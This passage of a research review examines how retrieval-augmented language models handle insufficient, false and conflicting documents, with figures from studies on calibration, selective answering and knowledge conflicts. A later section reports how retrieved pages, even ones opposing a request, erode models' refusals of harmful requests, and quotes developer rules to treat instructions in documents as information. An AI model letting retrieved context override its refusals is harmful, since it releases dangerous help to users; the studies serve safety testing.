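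The small model wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 6.44% of cases and wrongly declared it insufficient in 31.60%. For a safety control, the second kind of error is preferable because an unnecessary search only takes extra time. However, Li, Zou and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient if the system had found pages with the right titles, even if it hadn't kept the necessary sentences. Some of the "insufficient" verdicts they counted as wrong may therefore have been correct.

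### Measuring sufficiency by the model's success

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define sufficiency differently. They ask how often a particular model gets the right answer from the evidence it has:

p*(x) = probability that the model's answer is correct, given x

where x is the question together with the evidence available so far. Sufficiency is then a matter of degree, and it depends on the model. The same evidence can be enough for one model and too little for another.

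SuffiCE trains a model to predict, before it answers, the probability that its answer will be correct. The researchers first take a case with a known answer and show the model different parts of the evidence, such as a patient's history alone, the history with the physical examination, or the history with a scan. For each version, they have the model answer ten times and record the share of correct answers, p̂.

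They then show the same evidence in a prompt that tells the model not to solve the case, but to reply with one letter, A to answer now or S to seek more information. The program doesn't wait for the reply. It reads the scores that the model gives to the two letters, ℓ(A) and ℓ(S), and converts them into a confidence between 0 and 1:

c = exp(ℓ(A)) / [ exp(ℓ(A)) + exp(ℓ(S)) ]

Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

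L = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c)

For a given success rate p̂, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence c equals p̂. If the model succeeds four times out of ten, a confidence of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.67, while a confidence of 0.99 gives 2.77. Overconfidence raises the loss, and so does excessive caution when the evidence is good.

Varying the evidence within each case matters because a model can be well calibrated on average and still ignore the evidence. Suppose it diagnoses a patient correctly 20% of the time from the history and 100% of the time once it sees a biopsy. A confidence of 0.6 in both situations has the right average but doesn't help a doctor decide whether to order the biopsy. When Li, Shung and Stadie trained a model only on complete cases, its confidence was less accurate on every measure.

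The method was tested on two sets of clinical cases. In MIMIC, which consists of real emergency admissions, the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. In MedQA, which consists of cases based on questions from the United States medical licensing exam, the model has to name the diagnosis itself. One MedQA case describes a two-day-old boy who is vomiting and has not passed stool since birth. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells.

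| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The X-ray suggests an obstruction, which has several possible causes, and only the biopsy confirms the cause in this case. Before training, the model was almost certain at every stage. After training, it was still too confident when it had only the history, but a system with a confidence cut-off of, say, 0.8 would not have answered until it had the biopsy result.

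Across four models and three sets of questions, SuffiCE reduced the average squared gap between confidence and success rate by 20–60%. Simply rescaling the untrained confidence achieves much of that gain, and SuffiCE's reduction compared with rescaling was 5–28%. Unlike rescaling, SuffiCE also changes which cases the model is most confident about. When the model answered only the half of the MIMIC cases on which it was most confident, it got 95.5% right, against 89.9% with its untrained confidence. On MedQA the figures were 74.0% and 65.4%. The test sets contained only about 60 patients each, so these percentages could easily shift.

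The confidence levels did not carry over from one dataset to the other. A model trained on MIMIC, where most answers are right, was too confident on MedQA. A model trained on MedQA was too cautious on MIMIC and worse calibrated there than the untrained model, though it still ranked the cases better. A hospital adopting such a system from elsewhere would therefore need to recalibrate it on a few hundred of its own cases with confirmed diagnoses before trusting its percentages. Li, Shung and Stadie have not tested SuffiCE in real clinical work and say that its confidence should not replace clinical judgement.

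### Whose sufficiency?

Chen and colleagues define sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, whichever model reads them, while Li, Shung and Stadie define it as a property of the passages and the model together. The two definitions give different answers for the pump manual.

| Situation | Sufficient by the text? | Sufficient by the model's success? |
|---|---|---|
| No passage gives the torque, but the model remembers it correctly | No | Yes |
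| A passage gives the torque in a complicated table, which the model usually misreads | Yes | No |
| Only the withdrawn revision B is in the context, and the model follows it | Yes | No |

Chen and colleagues object to the first row. They argue that if developers reward a model for correct answers, it learns which questions it can already answer rather than whether the passages support an answer. They support this with a test on invented news events, which no model could have memorised. Four older methods that judge the evidence by the model's own answer scored 0.503–0.520, barely better than guessing, while RINSE scored 0.773. This is good evidence against those four methods, but the test did not include SuffiCE, which assesses the evidence before any answer exists and is trained partly on cases where the key passage is missing.

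Tests on MuSiQue suggest that a model trained with SuffiCE learns something about the text. Some MuSiQue questions need three paragraphs, each leading to the next. With only the first two, the model succeeded 6% of the time, yet its confidence before training was 0.71. After training, its confidence with those two paragraphs fell to 0.16 and rose only when the last paragraph was added.

The argument for including the model is that it often answers incorrectly even when the evidence is complete. In two MuSiQue examples described by Li, Shung and Stadie, the model had all three paragraphs but succeeded only 20% of the time on one question and 30% on the other. A test based only on the text would have passed both questions. Joren and colleagues also found that models given sufficient context gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

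With a text-based test, a company can promise that users will have something to check. An auditor can repeat the test later, and it remains valid when the company replaces its language model, but it doesn't measure whether the model will read the passages correctly. A success-based test estimates how often the answers will be wrong, which a hospital or an airline would want to limit. But developers have to retrain it for each new model and probably for each new kind of question, and it will pass an answer that comes entirely from the model's memory.

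For manuals and clinical guidelines, the text-based test should probably come first, because an answer without support in the documents defeats the purpose of retrieving them. A success-based test can then block questions that the model tends to get wrong even when it has the right page. Neither test handles the third row well in practice. Revision B is insufficient by the second definition because the answer is wrong, but a program given only revision B is unlikely to predict the error.

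### Trading coverage for accuracy

Whichever score a system uses, it needs a threshold below which it abstains. Researchers call this selective answering. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard quantities. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = P( g(x) = 1 )

selective risk = E[ loss | g(x) = 1 ]

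If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the selective risk is the error rate among the answers the system gives. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, also lowers the risk.

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports an example from a test with deliberately biased evidence. Per 100 questions, its results work out as follows:

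| Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6% | 53 | 47 |
| 80% | 62.0% | 50 | 30 |
| 50% | 78.0% | 39 | 11 |

Declining half the questions lets the system avoid 36 wrong answers, but it also gives up 14 right ones. This works only because the system's score separates good evidence from bad. When the researchers used an ordinary relevance score on the same questions, accuracy hardly improved as the system declined more of them, because the score was often high for passages that led to wrong answers.

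Joren and colleagues combined the model's own estimate that its answer was correct with the rater's verdict on whether the context was sufficient, and used a simple statistical model to predict which answers would be wrong. At the same coverage, this raised accuracy by more than 10% for the small model Gemma on HotpotQA in the range where accuracy was highest, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time and its own confidence already predicted most of the errors. The researchers also trained models to say "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

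An error rate of 22% when a system answers half the questions is far too high for torques or doses, and stricter limits can leave very few questions answered. The system in *SURE-RAG* (2026) had a risk of about 16% when it answered 30% of questions and 35% when it answered half. When the researchers set a strict limit on the risk, the system answered too few questions to be useful.

Where the score is good enough, developers can set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. They run the system on test cases with known answers and look for a threshold that satisfies

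P( answered and wrong ) ≤ α × P( answered )

where α is the highest acceptable error rate among answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) is one of several recent works that develop this approach. Low limits require a lot of test cases. Even if a system makes no errors at all, it has to answer about 300 independent cases before its developers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. None of the tests of engineering systems described earlier had that many questions that a person had scored as right or wrong.

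*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) states that such a guarantee also assumes future questions resemble the test cases. A new aircraft type or a reorganised manual could break that assumption without any visible sign, much as moving from MIMIC to MedQA disrupted SuffiCE's calibration. The right value of α depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Some questions also deserve a partial answer, which a single threshold does not allow.

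### Evidence that is sufficient but false

All of these tests can pass a false document. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how much this matters with GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that presents the same question with different sets of five passages. In one set, every passage supports the correct answer. In another, Setiawan replaced all the supporting passages with related ones that lack the answer. In a third, one passage gives a false answer and the rest give none. For example, one passage originally named Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and the altered version names Anne Archer but still reads naturally.

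Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and told them to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. The models tested by Chen and colleagues did far worse, probably because the passages in that test often lacked only a single fact, whereas Setiawan had removed all the support. With one misleading passage, Setiawan's models answered 41.6% of the questions on average. They repeated the false name or date in 63% of those answers and gave the correct one in only 3%.

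The models were told to check whether the context contained an answer, and it did, so they were not exactly disobeying. Telling them to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient before deciding reduced the figure only to 37.8%.

Setiawan then tried two checks that require the model to answer twice, once with the passages and once from memory. If the model abstains from memory or has low confidence in its closed-book answer, both checks simply accept the first answer. Otherwise they work differently:

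- The answer comparison measures how many words the two answers share and abstains if they differ too much.
- The contradiction check uses a second, smaller model trained to tell whether one text contradicts another. It compares every passage with the answer from memory and abstains if any passage contradicts it.

| Method | Misleading passage: questions answered | All passages correct: questions answered | Correct answers lost |
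|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | (baseline) |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Answer comparison | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column shows how often the other methods made a model abstain on questions it had answered correctly from good passages under the plain instruction. Both checks catch most of the false passages, but the answer comparison also rejects half of the correct answers, and the contradiction check rejects nearly a third. They also double the number of times the model has to run.

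The checks reject correct documents mainly because the models' memory is poor. From memory alone, the models could correctly answer only 12% of the questions in the misleading test. When a check caught an altered passage, it was therefore usually because the model remembered a different answer, often also a wrong one, and rarely because it knew the correct answer. A wrong memory contradicts a correct document just as readily as a false one. When memory and the altered passage agreed on the same wrong answer, the contradiction check approved it.

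Setiawan confirmed this for one model and one set of questions by giving the contradiction check the correct answer in place of the model's memory. The check then discarded 1.1% of correct answers, down from 30.5%, while the share of misleading cases answered stayed at about 7%. But when two of the five passages were irrelevant, the check discarded 58.3% of correct answers even with the correct answer to compare against. It may have flagged irrelevant passages as contradictory, though Setiawan did not look into this.

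No real system has the correct answer available, and Setiawan presents the two checks as diagnostic tools, not for deployment. A larger model with a better memory would presumably lose fewer correct answers, but GRAB-RAG has not tested one. Setiawan suggests looking for a comparison outside the model, such as a second, independent search. For the pump, the manufacturer's list of current revisions would provide such a comparison, and a program can check a revision letter against it without using a language model.

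## What models do when a document contradicts what they have learned

In Setiawan's test, models often repeated a false name or date from one altered passage, but they rarely knew the correct answer themselves. In a knowledge conflict, the model has its own answer and the document contradicts it. To create such a conflict, researchers record the model's closed-book answer, change the answer in a passage, and ask the question again with the altered passage in the context. The second answer may match the first, the passage or neither.

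In tests where a document contradicts what a model has learned, models have ranged from mostly ignoring the document to following it about 99% of the time. Much of the difference depends on how the researchers wrote the false text and what else they put in the prompt.

### Swapped names and coherent falsehoods

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a method called entity substitution. A program picks a question whose answer is a name, date or number, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same kind. For example, a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now says Taiwan, and the model has to say whom the country fought in the First World War. The researchers then calculated

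memorization ratio = p(memory) / [ p(memory) + p(document) ]

where p(memory) is the share of answers that match what the model learned and p(document) the share that match the altered passage. The ratio leaves out all other answers.

Researchers tested T5, an older Google model, after training it further on questions with passages. They did not record what the model answered without a passage, but used questions it had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. When the passage was altered to give a different answer, a version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. A version trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the rate rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

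Much of this memory came from the extra training. In one experiment, the ratio was 27.1% when the answer had appeared in the training questions and 1.5% when it had not. Longpre and colleagues considered reliance on memory a fault, since a model that ignores its passages cannot keep up with changing facts. Adding altered passages to the training reduced the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% and improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions by 4–7 percentage points. The same training would presumably also make a model more likely to follow a false document.

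*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that swapped names are too easy to detect. When "London" replaced "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the American capital and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still pointed to Washington, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. One passage describes the town of Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions its royal palace and an official government website. A second program checked that each passage supported its false answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation of that answer, to keep only firm memories.

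The models tended to keep their own answers when the passages had swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They mostly gave up those answers when the passages were coherent. The memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when the context held only two coherent false passages. Both tests used the same models, so the difference must come from the text. A withdrawn manual is more like a coherent passage, since its tables, drawings and instructions all give 110 N·m. A scanning error that changes one digit is more like a swapped name.

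Coherence may matter less for newer models. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) measured which answer Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rated as more probable after reading a contradicting passage. The model favoured the passage's answer in 88% of cases when the passage had swapped names and in 98% when the text was coherent, though the two sets contain different questions.

Models kept their memorized answers much more often when a passage in the context supported them. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 65% with one supporting and one contradicting passage, and still 50% with one supporting and two contradicting. These ratios don't measure accuracy, because GPT-4's closed-book answers to these questions were wrong almost half the time, and a passage written to contradict a wrong answer is sometimes true. In one case, the memorized answer named Martin Ransohoff as producer of the film *The Cardinal*,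 and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

### Drug doses and other altered values

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models followed a wrong document when their own answer was right, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the document was right. A test of only the first mistake would give a perfect score to a model that ignored every document.

ClashEval has 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote the 249 dose questions from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, and each answer is a number of milligrams. The researchers made ten altered versions of each source text by multiplying the dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. They altered names to three degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. They gave six models the altered and unaltered texts with a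 plain instruction to use them.

| Model | Followed the document when only the model was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o did, but followed correct ones equally often. A model can therefore resist false documents without becoming worse at using true ones. The documents contained far more errors than a real collection would, so the figures are not estimates of how often a system in real use goes wrong.

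Models followed a false value less often the further it was from the truth. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg in the reference text. Without the text, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It still answered 20 mg when the text gave 300 mg, but it answered 45 mg when the text gave 45 mg. A nurse or pharmacist would probably also notice a tenfold error, so the model offers the least protection against the errors that people are most likely to miss. The withdrawn torque for the pump, 110 N·m, is about 1.3 times the correct value and looks plausible.

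Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of that answer. For each 10-percentage-point increase in confidence, the model followed the document 4.5 points less often where the effect was strongest and about 1 point less often where it was weakest. This tendency is useful only if confident answers are usually right. On the dose questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 82%, but only 58% of its closed-book answers were correct.

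Retrieval still helped a great deal. With the correct text, GPT-4o got 86% of the doses right and Claude Opus 83%. Even GPT-4o got about one dose in seven wrong, although some of the questions may have been faulty, since a model wrote them.

Extra documents can make a model less likely to follow a false document, but also less likely to follow a true one. In a further test, each question came with four more documents on similar subjects. When GPT-4o's own answer was right, it followed the wrong document 38% of the time, down from 58% without the extra documents. Claude Opus followed the correct document 78% of the time when its own answer was wrong, down from 90%.

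### Well-known facts, obscure facts and recent events

A model's confidence in a fact depends partly on how often the fact appeared in its training text. Researchers usually estimate that frequency from the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting the answer it had learned and one contradicting it. Among responses that matched either passage, the share that kept the learned answer reached 80% for the most popular subjects.

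In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, divided into three groups by page views. In one version, the model saw a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, followed by the question. In another, the model answered first, then received a message saying that a new source disagreed and quoting the false sentence. The table shows how often each model then gave the false answer.

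| Model | False sentence alone, obscure facts | False sentence alone, well-known facts | After answering first, obscure facts | After answering first, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

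When the three commercial models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) saw only the false sentence, how well known the fact was made almost no difference to whether they accepted it. After giving their own answer, Claude and GPT were much less likely to accept a false sentence about a well-known fact than about an obscure one, but Gemini was not. The model had to have given that answer in an earlier turn of the conversation, as telling a commercial model what it had previously answered had little effect.

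Giving a model a single false sentence and then asking about it is an ambiguous test, because the model might treat it as a reading exercise. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the three commercial models gave the false answer only 6–12% of the time, so they could still answer from their own knowledge. Without the document, GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 52%, so following the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another.

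In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) explicitly allowed models to overrule the document. Their basic prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct when the two conflicted. The 3,629 questions concern news events, about half from before the models' training ended and half from after. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage and a false one of similar length and style.

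GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 43% of the time for the older events and 92% of the time for the newer ones. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini was 34% for older events and 81% for newer ones, while the rates for three other models were 80–82% and 89–94%. When given true passages about the newer events, GPT-5.1 answered correctly 87% of the time, so it accepted true and false accounts of those events about equally often.

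Without any passage, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 749 of the questions about older events. Lai and Huang's figures imply that when it was given a false passage, it switched to the false answer on about 63% of these, even though it was allowed to use its own knowledge.

A false document can also stop a model from giving a correct answer it knows, even when the model doesn't repeat the document's claim. Pham Van and Tran gave two models false contexts for questions the models had answered correctly on their own, and allowed them to use their own knowledge. Qwen3.5 then answered correctly only 8% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 12%. Llama abstained on most of the rest, which is much safer than giving a wrong torque value.

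None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at resisting false documents about facts they know. If a fact was not in their training text, they would still have nothing to check the document against, so memory protects least on the questions where people most need retrieval. The coupling bolt torque for one particular pump is probably more obscure than anything in these tests, so a model given only revision B will very likely answer 110 N·m.

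### Harmful requests

Models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, and retrieved text can also weaken this behaviour. An, Zhang and Dredze found in 2025 that models gave more harmful answers with retrieval than without it, even though about 95% of the retrieved documents were safe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) set out to explain this finding.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 987 harmful questions that could be answered from Wikipedia. They gave 346 of these, chosen to cover the types of harm more evenly, to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every question under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated harmless documents. The researchers supplied the documents directly, so that a system could not look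 safe just because its search had missed the dangerous page. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer, which here is the undesirable result.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
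| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some correct answers are harmless because they just describe historical events, so three safety classifiers also assessed each answer. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if at least two classifiers flagged it. The rates of harmful answers were lower than the rates in the table, but they were also highest when the documents included the answer and lowest when the documents were unrelated. All the information came from Wikipedia, so the models were not revealing anything secret, but the test shows that a page containing the answer can undo much of a model's training to refuse.

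The very low figures for unrelated documents partly reflect models declining for lack of information rather than because a question is harmful. In one example, Phi-4 received a harmful question without documents. It declined because the subject was harmful and suggested where to find support. When it received the same question with pages about gardening, it declined because the documents did not cover the subject. The second response is an abstention, which gives no protection once someone adds a page with the answer, whereas a refusal should hold whatever the collection contains. Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted the responses by the reason given and found that lack of information became a more common reason as the documents became less relevant. A developer who counts every declined question as a refusal will overestimate how safe the system is.

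Including the answer in the documents gives a better test of refusal, because a response that the information is missing would be false. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 still withheld the correct answer on about 59% of the questions, and Ministral on only 9%. Tests without documents did not reliably predict this behaviour. By the classifiers' count, Qwen 2.5 was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents included the answer.

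The models that were best at answering harmless questions from documents tended to answer fewer of the harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70). With only five models, this could be chance.

### Pages that warn against the request

Documents that covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful answers for Qwen 2.5 and slightly raised it for Phi-4. For the other three models, the rate stayed near or below its level without documents. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a larger effect, even with pages that oppose the request.

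One study paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, with 1,405 real web pages. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 (opposes the requested behaviour) to 5 (directly helps with it). Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then had to fetch a page and use its content to respond to the request. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings.

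| Page the model received | Average harmfulness of the responses |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| Related, and opposes the request | 2.25 |
| Related, and neutral | 2.71 |
| Related, and directly helps | 2.91 |

Pages with warnings, disclaimers or counterarguments raised the average score by 25%. The instruction to fetch a page can't explain the increase, because the models received the same instruction with the unrelated pages. The increase seems to come from the page's subject. When the researchers masked the words specific to the harmful subject but kept the page's opposition to it, the models went back to refusing.

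Most of the harm in these responses did not come from the pages. Nawal and colleagues traced the harmful details and often could not find them in the opposing page the model had read. In one case, a page with only evacuation and incident-reporting advice changed a full refusal into full compliance. The researchers suggest that a page on a dangerous subject activates related knowledge in the model, which then supplies the details. Whereas documents in the factual tests replaced what the model knew, a document that supported the refusal here brought out knowledge that the model would otherwise have withheld.

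The order of the request and the fetch also affects the score. When a model fetched a page in response to the harmful request, the score averaged 2.66 across all the related pages. When it fetched the page in reply to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request in the next message, the average was 2.44. Nawal and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already begun to act on. Pasting the page into the prompt without any fetching gave 2.47, so most of the increase comes from having the text in the context.

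The effect of the opposing pages varied greatly between models. Scores for the four Qwen 2.5 models rose by about 0.7 on average. Scores for the other four rose by only 0.2 on average, and Gemma 3's did not rise at all. This partly reconciles the two studies, since Qwen 2.5 was also the clear exception in RAG-Safety-Bench. The kind of request probably matters too. The requests in RAG-Safety-Bench are for specific facts that a small model often doesn't know, so without the right page it may fail to answer even if it doesn't refuse. In some HarmBench requests, the model has to compose something, which it can do without looking anything up.

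Commercial models were less affected. The opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, and those of two Gemini models by 0.4 and 0.6. The first three refused nearly all requests without a page and still refused most with one. The effect therefore seems to depend on how thoroughly developers have trained a model to refuse. A company that builds on a small open model has the most reason to test for it.

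Removing dangerous pages from the collection helps when the page contains the answer, but it does little about pages that are harmless in themselves. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 19% of the opposing pages and only 39% of the pages that directly helped. It worked better on finished responses. About 5.1% of responses written with a page still got through with a harmfulness score of 3 or more, compared with 3.6% of those written without one. But it also blocked 21–25% of acceptable responses. That would be a serious problem for a hospital or a chemical plant, where many legitimate questions concern dangerous substances.

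## Choosing between the document and the model

When the search returns only revision B and the model has learned 85 N·m, the torque the mechanic gets depends by default on tendencies the model acquired in training. Developers have tried to control the choice with written rules, changes to how the model picks each word, extra training, and separate programs that compare the two answers. Most of these methods favour either the document or the model in advance, so they work only where the favoured source is usually right.

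### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and use it in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to use good judgement about documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Anthropic may also give Claude more detailed guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and may train Claude on some guidelines that it doesn't publish widely.

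The constitution separates obeying a document from believing it. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take them into account as information but not follow them just because the email contains them. OpenAI's first Model Spec had a similar rule. In a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, it assumed that attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and required models to treat any instructions inside them as information. For conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, OpenAI uses a "Chain of Command", which its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply.

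Under an October 2025 qualification recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a model may in some cases treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, provided this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The August 2026 revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

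Rules about authority help when a document contains a hidden command. They do little for the mechanic, because they don't help determine whether 110 N·m is the correct torque for the bolt. Anthropic's advice on reliability is more relevant, but it depends on recognising a poor source, and revision B comes from the manufacturer and looks just as trustworthy as revision D.

### Amplifying the document

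Other methods change the arithmetic by which a model picks its next token. Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without. The model gives every possible token a score each time, and CAD combines the two scores, in the form given by Pham Van and Tran:

score(y) = (1 + α) · ℓ_doc(y) − α · ℓ_mem(y)

Here ℓ_doc(y) is the score of token y with the document, ℓ_mem(y) is its score from memory alone, and α is a weight that the developer chooses. In terms of probabilities, this is the same as

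p(y) ∝ p_doc(y)^(1+α) / p_mem(y)^α

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that each torque is a single token and the model considers only two. With revision B in the context it gives 110 a probability of 0.6 and 85 a probability of 0.4. From memory it gives 110 only 0.2 and 85 the other 0.8. With a weight of 1:

110: 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8

85: 0.4² / 0.8 = 0.2

Dividing each by their sum, 2.0, gives 0.9 for 110 and 0.1 for 85. The document had already shifted the odds on 110 from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of six, and CAD applies the same factor again to reach 9:1. This helps if the document corrects an outdated memory, but with revision B it turns a hesitant wrong answer into a confident one.

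AdaCAD, a later version, recalculates the weight for every token. It sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

α = ½ Σ p_doc · ln(p_doc / m) + ½ Σ p_mem · ln(p_mem / m)

where m is the average of the two distributions and each sum runs over all tokens. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have nothing in common. In the pump example α is only about 0.09, and the probability of 110 rises from 0.60 to 0.64. If the model had instead given 110 a probability of 0.9 with the document and 0.1 without, α would be about 0.37 and AdaCAD would raise 0.90 to 0.98. The method thus amplifies the document most where it disagrees most with the model, on the assumption that a large disagreement means the document contains something the model lacks.

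Pushing a model to rely on the document can also make it read the document less accurately. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined errors on versions of the MuSiQue and SQuAD question sets in which the passage contradicts what the models have learned. They counted an error when the model kept its own answer, and also when it gave up that answer but took the wrong one from the passage.

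| Method | MuSiQue: kept own answer | MuSiQue: misread passage | SQuAD: kept own answer | SQuAD: misread passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Instruction to follow the passage | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Changed decoding | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Changing the decoding nearly halved the first kind of error but more than doubled the second, so total errors rose slightly on both sets. Zhang and colleagues think that suppressing what the model knows also weakens its ability to evaluate the passage. The counts fit that explanation but don't prove it.

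### Making use of what the model knows

FaithfulRAG, which Zhang and colleagues built in response, first has the model write down its own view. The model lists what someone would need to know to answer the question, writes a short passage from memory, and extracts separate facts from that passage. The program then finds the parts of the retrieved text closest in meaning to those facts, since these are most likely to confirm or contradict them. The model answers from these parts, judges whether the answer is reliable, and brings in more of the original text if it is not. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. Both tests score the model on following the passage, so they don't measure what happens when the passage is false.

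In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on called TCR that gives the model three extra signals with each question. These measure whether the passage is on the subject, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. To separate the first two, the researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement for each. One encoder learned to place both the paraphrase and the contradiction close to the original fact, because all three share a subject. Another learned to place only the paraphrase close. A statement that the first encoder places close to the original and the second places far from it is probably a contradiction.

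Ye and colleagues report that TCR reduced the rate at which misleading passages overrode the model by 29.3 percentage points compared with prompting alone. It also raised the rate at which passages filled gaps in the model's knowledge by 21.4 points. But the second signal, as they define it, compares the passage with the question. A question asking for a torque value doesn't contain that value, so this signal seems unable to distinguish revision B from revision D.

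Astute RAG relies more heavily on the model's memory. If the model knows something relevant, it writes its own passage and answers from that together with the retrieved ones. GenRead ignores the retrieved documents altogether. Knowledgeable-R1 trains the model so that the context interferes less with its own knowledge. Pham Van and Tran did not test it because it requires eight GPUs and no trained version has been released.

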